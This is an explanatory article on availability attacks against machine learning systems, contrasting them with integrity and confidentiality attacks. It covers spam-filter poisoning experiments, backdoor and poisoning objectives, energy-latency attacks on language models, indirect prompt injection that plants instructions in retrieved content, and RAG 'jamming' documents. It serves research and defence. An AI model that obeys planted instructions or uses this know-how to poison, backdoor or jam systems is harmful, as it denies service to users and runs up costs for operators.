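# Availability attacks on machine learning systems, and how they differ from integrity and confidentiality attacks

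## Background: three security goals and the parts of a machine learning system

An availability attack on a machine learning system denies legitimate users timely, reliable or useful service. Machine learning systems, such as spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots, are programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An attacker can make such a system less useful by causing it to reject legitimate input, lowering its overall accuracy, making data useless for training, or making each answer slower and more expensive to produce. Researchers distinguish these attacks from integrity attacks, which make a system give a wrong result that serves the attacker, and from confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data, the model or its users.

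### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The terms confidentiality, integrity and availability come from ordinary computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), a standard for grading federal agencies' systems by risk. Confidentiality means letting only authorised people see information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information", wording that also appears in the U.S. Code's definition of information security. The words "and use" matter for machine learning because a model can respond promptly to every request and still be useless.

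Agencies rate each goal separately because, for a given system, a failure in one can do much more harm than a failure in another. In one of NIST's examples, public information is rated low impact for confidentiality but moderate for integrity and availability.

Email filters have suffered all three kinds of attack, some in the laboratory and some in real use. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the availability of SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, by adding spam full of ordinary English words to its training mail. The retrained filter then classed legitimate mail as spam, which gives users little reason to leave it on.

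In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported masses of spam as "not spam" so that the filter would learn from those reports and let their own messages through. Bursztein does not report that any attempt succeeded. The aim is typical of an integrity attack, because the spammers gain nothing if Gmail stops working and would prefer that it work normally for everyone else.

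The confidentiality case involves a commercial email filter from the security company Proofpoint. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the filter put its scores in the headers of processed emails, and an outsider who collected enough of them could build a copy of the classifier and study which emails score well. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed how useful such a copy would be. It said that the score was an interim value in one spam engine, that the product did not block mail directly on that score, and that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, with a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. A vendor has an interest in a low rating, but the technical points are specific enough to take seriously. The NVD entry also says that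 the attacker's final goal is to get malicious email delivered. A confidentiality attack can therefore be preparation for an integrity attack, and classifying an incident by its first step may give a different result from classifying it by its goal.

### From collected data to answers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, divides the life of a system into training and deployment stages. Attackers can target different parts of the system at each stage.

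Training starts with data, which a spam filter's operator gathers from received mail, so anyone who can send an email can add to it. Developers of large language models gather text from across the web, which gives attackers more opportunities. Publishers of some training sets distribute a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

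In supervised learning, the most common way to train classifiers, each item also needs a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". An attacker may control the text, the label, or both. Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker who writes the body of an email but whose messages always enter the training set as spam. The Gmail spammers also controlled the labels, because they pressed the button that supplied them. Researchers call an attack that leaves the labels alone "clean-label", and it is usually harder to carry out.

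The training algorithm then turns the data into parameters, the stored numbers that determine how the model responds. In SpamBayes these come from simple counts. Let *s* be the share of spam messages that contain a given word and *h* the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The word's raw spam score is

score = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 0.09, so it indicates legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages that contain the word. It now occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam messages, which raises *s*, the fraction of spam containing the word, to 0.10 and the score to 0.5. The word no longer indicates legitimate mail, although the attacker never had access to the filter.

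This is poisoning, which means changing training data or model parameters so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the attacker's share of the training data, which in this example is 100 messages out of 2,100, or just under 5%.

Some attackers can alter a model's parameters without going through the training data. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and a malicious participant can send harmful ones. Developers also build on models trained by other organisations, so a supplier can provide a model that is already compromised. An attacker can also alter the training code, for example through a third-party library it depends on. Any of these routes can be used to install a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small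 square of white pixels in an image. The attacker needs access twice, first to plant the backdoor and later to present the trigger.

After training, the operator deploys the model and users send it queries. At this stage, an attacker can manipulate the inputs. An adversarial example is an input modified, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the trained model gets it wrong. The attacker exploits a weakness already in the model without changing the model.

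Systems that combine a language model with search or document retrieval can also be attacked through the content they retrieve. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a third party who controls a web page or file can place instructions in it that the model may follow. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the attacker does not need to query the system.

The last stage is the system's output, which can leak information, as Proofpoint's headers did. An attacker can learn more from a detailed output, such as one that includes confidence values as well as a verdict. Other software may also treat an output as a command and carry it out without a person checking it, even when the output is bad.

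Classifiers make two kinds of error, and the difference matters in studying availability. A false positive is a legitimate input that the system treats as hostile, such as a real email lost to a spam filter. A false negative is a hostile input that the system treats as legitimate, such as spam that reaches the inbox. The spam filter SpamBayes also has a third verdict, "unsure", which by default it gives to messages with an overall score between 0.15 and 0.9. Nelson and colleagues consider a legitimate message marked "unsure" nearly as bad as a false positive, because a filter that is unsure about everything saves its user no time.

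### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. A spammer may know exactly how a filter works but be able to change it only by sending mail.

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture and the settings of its training run. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send queries and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them to test how a defence holds up in the worst case.

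Definitions of a white-box attack vary. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows either the learning algorithm or the model's source code. The same attack could be grey-box under NIST's definition, so the label alone is a poor guide to how realistic an attack is. It is safer to check what the attacker in a given experiment knew or had access to.

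### How a language model writes

An ordinary image classifier does nearly the same amount of computation for every picture of a given size. A language model's computation varies more because the length of its answer is not fixed in advance. Sponge examples, which are inputs built to make a model use as much energy or time as possible, exist for some image classifiers too.

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer. Generation continues until the software picks this token or the answer reaches a limit set by the operator.

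Every output token therefore needs its own run through the model. In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, each run has a fixed part and a part that grows with the amount of text already present, because the model relates the new token to all the earlier ones. If the fixed part costs *a* and each earlier token adds *b*, then generating an answer of *T* tokens after a prompt of *P* tokens costs roughly

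*aT* + *b*(*PT* + *T*²/2)

Computation grows roughly in proportion to length for short texts, where the first term dominates, but faster for long ones, where the squared term becomes significant. Generating a 10,000-token answer takes at least a hundred times as much computation as generating a 100-token answer to the same prompt. The server also stores intermediate results for each token until the answer is finished, which takes up memory that other users' requests need.

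Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate working before the final answer, and each token of this working takes as much computation as any other token. The amount of working varies with the question, and a one-line reply can follow thousands of tokens that the user may never see. An attacker can therefore greatly increase the computation a request uses while the visible answer stays short and correct.

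### Traffic floods and worst-case inputs

The familiar way to take a service offline is to flood it with more requests than the server can handle. Each request takes little computation to process and the harm comes from the number of them, so the attacker needs a lot of bandwidth or many machines.

An algorithmic complexity attack needs far fewer requests, because each one triggers the worst case of an algorithm that is normally fast. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) demonstrated this on hash tables, which programs use to store and look up items quickly. A hash function assigns each item to one of many buckets. Ordinary items spread out across the buckets, and adding *n* of them takes time proportional to *n*. If all the items land in one bucket, the program must compare each new item with every earlier one, and the time grows with *n*².

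Crosby and Wallach needed only about an hour of computation to find enough colliding strings for two versions of the programming language Perl. Each version took almost two hours to insert about 90,000 strings that collided in it, but under two seconds to insert strings that collided only in the other version.

They then attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions. On their machine Bro could normally process about 1,200 connection requests a second, but under attack it managed only 24. A carefully ordered stream of just 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem could send, made Bro drop 71% of its traffic. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a plain flood of more than 400 kilobits a second would have overwhelmed the same machine, so the ordered stream needed roughly 25 times less bandwidth. The attack only slowed the web cache Squid, which took 14.6 minutes to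 load a set of hostile addresses, compared with 10.6 minutes for random ones.

A program can protect its hash tables by choosing the hash function at random from a suitable family when it starts, so that an attacker cannot predict which items will collide. Crosby and Wallach distinguish this case, where an operation is slow only because someone chose a poor algorithm, from operations that inherently require a lot of computation, such as the decryption a secure web server performs for each new visitor. They suggest that it may make sense to require the client to do some work before the server performs these operations.

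Text generation looks much more like the decryption case. A long answer takes a lot of computation because the model has to compute every token, and legitimate users often want long answers. Defenders have no equivalent of swapping the hash function, so they have to limit the work, charge for it, or work out which requests deserve it.

Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-driven nature of machine learning, and leave ordinary attacks on the hosting platform to conventional cybersecurity. The taxonomy therefore excludes a flood of junk traffic that knocks out a chatbot's web server, even though the chatbot's users lose their service.

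## How availability attacks have been defined since 2006

Definitions since 2006 have differed on what an attacker must do to a learning system for it to count as an availability attack. Early definitions concern filters that block legitimate input. Later ones also include models that make errors of every kind and models that are slow or expensive to run. Vassilev and colleagues leave floods of junk traffic out of their taxonomy.

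### Eight classes of attack

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in *Can machine learning be secure?* (2006). They extended it in *The security of machine learning* (2010) and tied it to a formal model of attack and defence.

The 2010 version sorts attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. Influence is either causative, meaning the attacker changes what the classifier learns through control over training data, or exploratory, meaning the attacker leaves training alone and works on the finished classifier. The security violation is either integrity, where harmful input gets through, or availability, where the attacker denies service, usually by making the classifier reject harmless input. Specificity separates targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, from indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class of inputs.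 An attacker can combine these properties in any way, giving eight classes, though Barreno and colleagues regard each property as a spectrum.

They illustrate the classes with hypothetical attacks on a spam filter that looks only at which words a message contains, not their order. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer rearranges the words of a planned sales pitch into an innocent message and sends that first. The filter learns that these words are harmless and later lets the pitch through. In a causative availability attack, the attacker sends spam padded with words from ordinary mail, as Nelson and colleagues did to SpamBayes, and the filter begins to block ordinary mail. The attacker has the same access in both cases, and the attacks differ only in the error they aim to cause.

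Barreno and colleagues treat availability attacks as attacks that cause false positives because they were writing about spam filters, virus scanners and intrusion detectors, which stand between the outside world and something worth protecting. They say such a classifier should keep attackers away from the system's assets (the integrity goal) and stop them from interfering with normal operation (the availability goal). False negatives defeat the integrity goal by letting attackers in, while false positives defeat the availability goal by turning legitimate users away, even if no server crashes. In one of their examples, an unscrupulous merchant wants an intrusion detector to block customers on their way to a competitor's web shop.

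### The game between attacker and defender

Barreno and colleagues model the conflict as a game in which the defender moves first. The exploratory version runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for generating the inputs that the classifier will face.
3. The defender trains on data that the attacker does not control, which produces a classifier *f*.
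4. The attacker's procedure generates the evaluation data *E*, using whatever the attacker knows about the training data and *f*. It may include queries to the classifier.
5. Both players add up the cost of the classifier's verdicts.

In the causative version the attacker also chooses a procedure that shapes the training data, and so has a hand in *f* as well as in *E*. The total cost in both versions is

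total cost = Σ *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*)

where the sum runs over every input *x* in *E*, *f*(*x*) is the classifier's verdict, *y* is the correct label and *C* is the cost of that combination to the defender. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assume that whatever the defender loses the attacker gains, although their arguments do not depend on it.

The form of *C* depends on the kind of attack. Suppose *E* holds 900 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages, and a poisoned filter blocks 300 of the legitimate messages and lets through 5 of the spam messages. An availability attacker who gains one point for each legitimate message blocked scores 300. An integrity attacker who gains one point for each spam message let through scores 5 from the same filter. A targeted attacker who wants to block a single message from a business rival scores 1 if the filter blocks it and 0 if not, whatever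 happens to the other 999.

The game also raises the question of how much training data an attacker needs to control. Barreno and colleagues cite a general result that Kearns and Li proved in 1993. If the learner is aiming for an error rate of at most *ε*, an attacker can in general prevent it from succeeding by controlling a share *β* of the training examples, where

*β* ≥ *ε* / (1 + *ε*)

For a target error of 10%, the attacker needs about 9.1% of the data. To see where the formula comes from, suppose two candidate rules disagree about only one kind of input, which makes up a share *ε* of honest data. The attacker contributes only that input, with the wrong label. Correctly labelled copies then make up (1 − *β*)*ε* of the training set, and wrongly labelled copies make up *β*. When the two shares are equal, the data support both rules equally, and solving for *β* gives the threshold. Barreno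 and colleagues list the result under both integrity and availability because it holds for errors in either direction.

This result concerns an attacker with complete freedom over the examples they control. Barreno and colleagues generally assume a strong attacker, who knows the training algorithm and often something about the training set, because they would rather overestimate the threat than underestimate it.

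### Denying service without touching the training data

Exploratory availability attacks fit this scheme least well. Barreno and colleagues observe that the class includes almost any ordinary denial-of-service attack, but that such attacks on the learning components of systems "are not common". They suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service and cannot influence training has easier ways to do it.

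They therefore rely on hypothetical cases. In one, an attacker sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, and bounce messages, holiday replies and angry responses bury the victim's real mail. In another, an intrusion prevention system blocks any machine that launches an attack, so the attacker launches some that appear to come from an innocent machine.

A third case resembles later energy-latency attacks, which increase the computation, energy or time a model spends on an input. Some spam filters of the period used image processing to find advertisements in attached pictures, which took much longer than checking text. An attacker could send many emails with images, and processing them would delay other messages or perhaps block them. This attack depends on sending many emails, whereas a single sponge example takes a lot of energy or time to process.

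In both email cases, the user loses service even if the filter classifies every message correctly. Barreno and colleagues allow for this by saying that availability attacks "usually" work through false positives, but their formula handles it badly. It adds up the costs of individual verdicts, so counting the delay would require assigning a cost to a correctly classified image and using that cost to represent the harm to everyone else's mail. Their verbal definition is broader than their formula, which leaves out the harm that matters most for today's language models.

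### From false positives to errors of every kind

Several of the same researchers revised the definition a year later. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) define an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable".

A poisoned spam filter that guesses at random blocks half of all legitimate mail and delivers half of all spam. Under the 2010 definition, this is both an availability violation and an integrity violation, while under the 2011 definition it is simply an availability attack, because the filter is unusable. The 2011 definition also suits models that are not used for security. A classifier that sorts photographs by animal has no "hostile" category, so it cannot produce false positives in Barreno and colleagues' sense, but it can still be wrong so often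 that it is useless.

Huang and colleagues did not use the new definition consistently. A few lines later, they still explain availability as the wrongful filtering of benign input, and they describe the attacker in their version of the game as looking for false positives. The paper can therefore be cited in support of either definition.

They also added privacy as a third type of violation, for attacks that use a system's responses to infer confidential information. They discuss it separately because it differs in kind from the other two. Their game ends by comparing predictions with correct labels, but an attacker can learn a great deal even when every prediction is correct.

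In the survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) based their definitions on control over outputs instead of types of error. An integrity attack induces outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing. If that behaviour keeps people from getting meaningful outputs or using the system's features, the attack falls under availability. Taken literally, this makes availability attacks a special case of integrity attacks. Papernot and colleagues describe the two as closely related in goal and method, but add that the goals may differ even where the means are similar. Most availability attacks they knew of worked by poisoning the training data or lowering the model's confidence, and integrity attackers used many of the same techniques.

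The survey also broadened the range of harms that count. Under its definition, an availability attack may reduce a system's quality (such as the consistency of its answers), its performance (such as its speed), or access to it. An attack that slows a model down therefore counts even if the model makes no mistakes.

Starting from outputs also changes what a false positive means. Papernot and colleagues class an attack that causes false positives in a face recognition system as an integrity attack, which seems to contradict Barreno and colleagues. They differ because a positive result from a spam filter means the message should be kept out, while a positive result from a face recognition lock means the person should be let in. The useful distinction is between wrongly admitting something and wrongly refusing it, and a false positive can be either, depending on what the classifier is built to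 detect.

Papernot and colleagues also argue that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation" and makes sense only for the system and surroundings in which the model operates. Their example is a driverless car that an attacker forces to stop by manipulating what its cameras see. In the 2016 version, the denial of service is that the car halts traffic on the highway. In the version published in 2018, it is that the owner cannot use the car. The attack on the vision model is the same in both versions but the victims differ, so whether an attack denies service depends on whose service is being considered.

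Researchers who study poisoning kept using a narrower definition based on accuracy. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) and Cinà and colleagues' survey of poisoning attacks treat an availability attack as one that causes errors on all inputs. Vassilev and colleagues say that Cinà and colleagues' framework inspired their own classification of poisoning. In that classification, availability poisoning typically degrades a model on all inputs, while targeted poisoning and backdoors violate integrity on a small set of inputs.

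The newer rule merges two properties that Barreno and colleagues kept separate, the kind of harm and how widespread it is. If an attacker trains a filter to block one particular message, that is a targeted availability attack in the 2010 taxonomy. Under the newer rule, it is targeted poisoning and therefore an integrity attack, even though it still keeps the message from its recipient.

### Timely and reliable access

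In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues return to the vocabulary of ordinary computer security. They define an "availability breakdown" in predictive AI, such as a classifier, as deliberate interference that disrupts "timely and reliable access" to the system for other people and programs that rely on it. For generative AI, such as a chatbot, the corresponding phrase is "timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality".

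The wording resembles NIST's 2004 definition of availability but drops the words "and use". A strict reader could conclude that a poisoned classifier that answers immediately but wrongly is still available. Vassilev and colleagues clearly do not intend this, since they discuss availability poisoning at length, so "reliable" has to cover the reliability of the answers as well as the chance of getting one.

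Vassilev and colleagues write that attackers can cause an availability breakdown in predictive AI by poisoning the training data, altering the model's parameters, or sending energy-latency inputs to a deployed model. An energy-latency attacker only needs to be able to query the model. They add that users typically feel the effects of an availability attack after deployment, even if the attack took place during training.

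The examples given for generative AI use indirect prompt injection. The planted instructions may set the model a time-consuming task before it answers, forbid it to use a tool such as web search, or make it format its output so that other software cannot process it. Only the first relies on extra computation. In the other two, the model may respond promptly, but the user loses a function or receives unusable output.

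The NIST taxonomy includes slowing down a language model as an availability attack, but the index at the front lists energy-latency attacks only under predictive AI. The index's availability entries for generative AI are data poisoning, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection. Yet the diagram for generative AI shows "Increased Computation" as an availability attack, and the time-consuming tasks have their own identification number in the text. NIST announced in June 2025 that it had found an error on the page where the index begins, so these entries may change. NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year.

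Vassilev and colleagues draw availability, integrity and privacy as separate circles, but several techniques appear in more than one. Their index lists clean-label poisoning and model poisoning, for example, under both availability and integrity. The circles separate attackers' goals, so knowing the technique is not enough to classify an attack. Attacks on generative AI can also have a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output. A person who tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions may receive an accurate answer without disrupting service for other users.

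Security practitioners place more emphasis on the victim's costs in their own lists. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes "Unbounded Consumption" in its list of risks for language model applications. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has entries for denial of service and for cost harvesting, which means running up the victim's operating costs. An operator with plenty of spare capacity could suffer cost harvesting without denial of service, because its bill would grow while users noticed no delay. A definition based on access does not obviously cover that case unless the operator eventually runs out of money or cuts back the service.

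The table compares the definitions in the main taxonomies.

| Source | What makes an attack an availability attack | Place of slow or costly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues (2010) | It denies service, usually because the classifier rejects harmless input | A hypothetical case about image filtering |
| Huang and colleagues (2011) | It causes so many errors of both kinds that the system is effectively unusable | Not in the definition |
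| Papernot and colleagues (2016) | It reduces the quality, performance or accessibility of the system | Speed is part of the definition |
| Vassilev and colleagues (2025), predictive AI | It disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system's services | Energy-latency attacks are a class of their own |
| Vassilev and colleagues (2025), generative AI | It disrupts other users' timely and consistent access to outputs or functionality | Increased computation and time-consuming tasks |

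### The attackers' objectives as formulas

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "availability" for attackers who are solving different problems. Writing these problems in a common notation makes the differences easier to see.

Take indiscriminate poisoning, which is meant to raise a model's error on all or most inputs. Let *D* be the clean training data, *D*′ the data the attacker adds, *V* a set of legitimate test inputs with correct labels, and *L* the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The attacker's problem is

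choose *D*′ to maximise *L*(*V*, *θ*\*), where *θ*\* is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *D*′, *θ*)

The defender obtains the parameters *θ*\* by training on the combined data. The poisoning rate limits the size of *D*′, and a clean-label attacker also cannot choose the labels.

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. The defender trains the model to minimise the loss, and the attacker picks the data that makes the trained model perform as badly as possible on *V*. Solving the problem takes a lot of computation, because in the most direct approach the attacker has to train a new model to test each candidate poison. Vassilev and colleagues mention versions for several kinds of model. In a regression, for example, *L* may be the mean squared error. Restricting *V* to legitimate messages gives Barreno and colleagues' original notion of availability,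 because every error on *V* is then a false positive.

An integrity attacker who wants to plant a backdoor faces the same inner training problem but wants something else from it. If *t* is the trigger and *l* the label the attacker wants, the problem becomes

choose *D*′ to maximise the share of inputs *x* for which *f*(*x* with *t*) = *l*, while keeping *L*(*V*, *θ*\*) ≤ *L*₀ + *δ*

where *f* is the model with parameters *θ*\*, *L*₀ is its loss without any attack and *δ* is a small allowance. The loss on ordinary test data, which the availability attacker tries to drive up, is here something the attacker has to keep down. A model with 5% error that rises to 50% under indiscriminate poisoning should stay close to 5% under a good backdoor. This is the clearest formal difference between the two kinds of poisoning, and it implies that a defender who monitors overall accuracy has a good chance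 of noticing the first attack and very little chance of noticing the backdoor.

Integrity attacks on a finished model need no training data. In the standard formulation that Papernot and colleagues present, the attacker looks for the smallest change *r* to an input *x* that produces the chosen label:

minimise the size of *r*, such that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* is still a valid input

An attacker who will accept any wrong label replaces the condition with *f*(*x* + *r*) ≠ *f*(*x*), assuming the model classifies *x* correctly.

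For an energy-latency attack, let *c*(*f*, *x*) be the computation, energy or time that the model *f* spends on input *x*. The attacker's problem is

choose *x* from the permitted inputs to maximise the expected value of *c*(*f*, *x*)

The formula uses an expectation because language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. The formula does not include the correct label, so the attack can succeed even if every answer is right. If the operator caps the prompt length, the attacker can increase the resources a request uses mainly by making the answer longer. The operator's limit on output length therefore also limits the resources any single request can use.

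This objective describes only the attacker's own request, while NIST's definition concerns other users. Maximising *c* harms other users if they share hardware with the attacker and the hardware is busy enough for their requests to wait. Otherwise the loss falls on whoever pays for the computation. A large measured increase in *c* therefore shows that the model did more work, but does not by itself show that anyone lost service.

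Confidentiality attacks have an objective in which neither errors nor computation appear. Let *S* be the secret, such as whether a certain person's record was in the training data, and let *A* be the model's answers to the attacker's queries. The information gained is

*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

where *H*(*S*) measures the attacker's uncertainty about the secret before asking and *H*(*S* | *A*) measures what remains on average afterwards, both in bits. The attacker chooses the queries that maximise *I*, within whatever number the operator allows. If a secret has 1,024 equally likely values, the initial uncertainty is 10 bits. A query whose answer always rules out half of the remaining values gains one bit, so ten such queries reveal the secret completely. The model can answer all ten promptly and correctly.

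## Attacks that make a system reject legitimate input

Spam filters, intrusion detectors and chatbots are all designed to reject some input. An attacker can make them reject legitimate users' input by causing a filter to associate ordinary input with attacks, or by giving a language model text that makes an ordinary question look dangerous or impossible to answer. Some of the earliest examples involve network filters that generated their own blocking rules.

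### Filters that write their own blocking rules

Polygraph learned signatures from examples of malicious traffic to detect polymorphic viruses, which change their code from one copy to the next so that no fixed fingerprint matches them all. Barreno and colleagues describe two attacks that Newsome and colleagues published in 2006. In both, the attacker adds irrelevant features to the malicious traffic that Polygraph trains on.

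The effect depends on the learning algorithm. One of Polygraph's algorithms produced a conjunction, a rule that blocks traffic only if it contains every feature on a list. If the irrelevant features get onto the list, the attacker can leave them out of the real virus so that it passes, which is an integrity attack. Another algorithm, similar to a naive Bayes classifier, weighed each feature separately and added up the evidence. In the correlated outlier attack, an availability attack on this algorithm, the attacker picks features that also occur in harmless traffic. The algorithm learns to treat them as signs of a virus, and the filter starts blocking the harmless traffic. Switching between these algorithms therefore doesn't solve the problem alone.

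Autograph, a system that generated signatures for computer worms, had a weakness in how it labelled its data. It flagged machines as infected based on their behaviour, mainly whether they were scanning the network, and then inferred blocking rules from patterns in their traffic. In the "allergy attack" that Chung and Mok published in 2006, the attacker's machine scans the network so that Autograph flags it as infected, then sends packets that imitate legitimate traffic to a particular resource, such as a website. Autograph learns a rule that blocks this pattern, which cuts off the resource's real visitors.

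Autograph applies the wrong label itself because it treats everything a scanning machine sends as part of an attack, so the attacker never has to change a label directly. Chung and Mok also showed that attackers can easily fake some of the parts of web requests that detectors use as features. Barreno and colleagues recommend that a detector learn from features of the intrusion itself, because an attacker can't add those to legitimate traffic as easily.

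### How ten emails can ruin a spam filter

SpamBayes also weighs each feature separately, and Nelson and colleagues' attacks on it come with enough detail to follow what happens to a single word. The filter does not use a word's raw score, *s* / (*s* + *h*), directly. It smooths the score first, so that a word it has seen only once or twice does not count as near-certain evidence. With the kind of smoothing SpamBayes uses, the result has the form

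smoothed score = (*km* + *nr*) / (*k* + *n*)

where *r* is the raw score, *n* is the number of training messages containing the word, *m* is a neutral value for unknown words and *k* is the weight given to that neutral value.

Suppose the training set has 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages, with *m* = 0.5 and *k* = 1. A supplier's name appears in two legitimate messages and no spam, so its smoothed score is about 0.17. An attacker sends ten emails containing the name, and the filter trains on them as spam. The name now appears in 10 of 510 spam messages, and its smoothed score rises to about 0.81. If the same ten emails also contain a common word that appeared in 250 legitimate and 100 spam messages, that word's score only rises from 0.29 to 0.30. But most of the different words in a person's mail are uncommon, so a few attack emails can change the scores of a large part of the vocabulary.

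SpamBayes scores a whole message by combining its word scores with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool the results of independent statistical tests. After an attack the word scores are not independent, because the same few emails raised them all. The filter still counts each one as separate evidence, so a legitimate message with many affected words can look like certain spam.

In a dictionary attack, the attacker wants to block legitimate mail in general and does not know which words it will contain. The best strategy is to put every possible word, symbol and misspelling into the attack emails. Nobody can do this, but the researchers simulated its effect. They also tested two practical word lists, the dictionary from the spell checker Aspell and the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet discussions.

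Barreno and colleagues report results for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, drawn from a public collection based on emails from Enron. The poisoning rate was 1%, or about ten emails. The table shows how the filter then classified new mail.

| Attack | Legitimate mail delivered | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
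| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it includes slang and common misspellings found in real emails. Under every attack, the filter also caught more spam than it did without one, so an operator who checked only how much spam got through would conclude that the filter had improved. The dictionary attack differs in this way from poisoning that raises a model's error on all kinds of input.

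The experiments assume that the operator retrains the filter on all incoming mail. But a 90,000-word email would stand out to anyone who opened it, and a simple limit on message length might stop it.

A focused attack blocks one particular email that the attacker expects, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker guesses which words it will contain and sends spam containing them. Nelson and colleagues modelled this by letting the attacker guess each word correctly with a fixed probability. At the same 1% poisoning rate, the filter delivered the target 78% of the time when the attacker knew 10% of its words, 30% of the time when they knew 30%, and 5.8% of the time when they knew half. When the attacker knew 90% of the words, the filter never marked the target as legitimate.

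Partial knowledge is enough because correct guesses help the attacker much more than omissions hurt. The attack emails sharply raise the spam scores of the words they contain. They lower the scores of omitted words only a little, because they slightly increase the total number of spam messages and so slightly reduce the share that contains those words.

The attacker need not be a business rival. Barreno and colleagues suggest that a spammer might want to make the filter so unreliable that its user turns it off and sees the spammer's advertisements. This denial of service is a way to get spam delivered, which is the usual goal of an integrity attack.

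### Rejecting training data that does harm

The researchers' defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. Vassilev and colleagues expand the initials differently but mean the same defence. It works as follows:

1. The defender draws several small training sets from mail already in the inbox, each paired with a quiz set of messages whose correct labels are known.
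2. For each pair, the defender trains one filter without the new message and one with it.
3. The defender compares how many legitimate and spam messages the two filters classify correctly on the quiz set, and averages the change over all the pairs.
4. The defender rejects the new message if either average falls unusually far.

To decide what counts as unusual, the defender runs the same test on a calibration sample of existing messages. If Δ is the change in correct classifications that a message causes, the rule is

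reject if Δ < median of the calibration changes − 3 × their standard deviation

RONI rejected every dictionary email in the experiments. Each one's effect on the error rates was more than five standard deviations from the median, so the threshold did not need careful tuning. This brought the filter back up to delivering 95% of legitimate mail, compared with 97% before the attack.

RONI rejected far fewer focused attack emails, from 7% when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words to 25% when the attacker knew them all. The test detects the harm from a dictionary email because the email damages the scores of words that appear throughout the quiz sets, but a focused email damages the scores of words from one future message, and the quiz sets may contain nothing like it. The defender can't fix this by adding the target to the quiz set, because only the attacker knows which message it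 is. With RONI in place, an attacker who knew at least half of the target's words still kept about 80% of targets from being delivered normally.

The defence also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary training mail, although the filter then caught 87% of spam instead of 80%, perhaps because some of the rejected messages had been making it less accurate. Training took about a hundred times as long in an unoptimised version, because the defender must train and test several filters for every new message. RONI may also reject the first examples of a new type of spam if they resemble legitimate mail, which would slow the filter's learning. Barreno and colleagues leave open whether the protection justifies these drawbacks.

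### Documents that stop a language model from answering

An attacker can produce a similar effect in a chatbot without retraining anything. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up documents and gives them to the language model with the user's question. The system converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It does the same with the question and retrieves the *k* closest documents, where *k* is often five. If the collection includes web pages, reviews or customer feedback, outsiders can add to it.

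*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that adding a single document can stop a RAG system from answering a chosen question. The paper calls this attack jamming and the document a blocker. A restaurant owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. Jamming may be harder to notice than a false answer, because a refusal contains no claim that the user can check and users are used to chatbots declining to answer.

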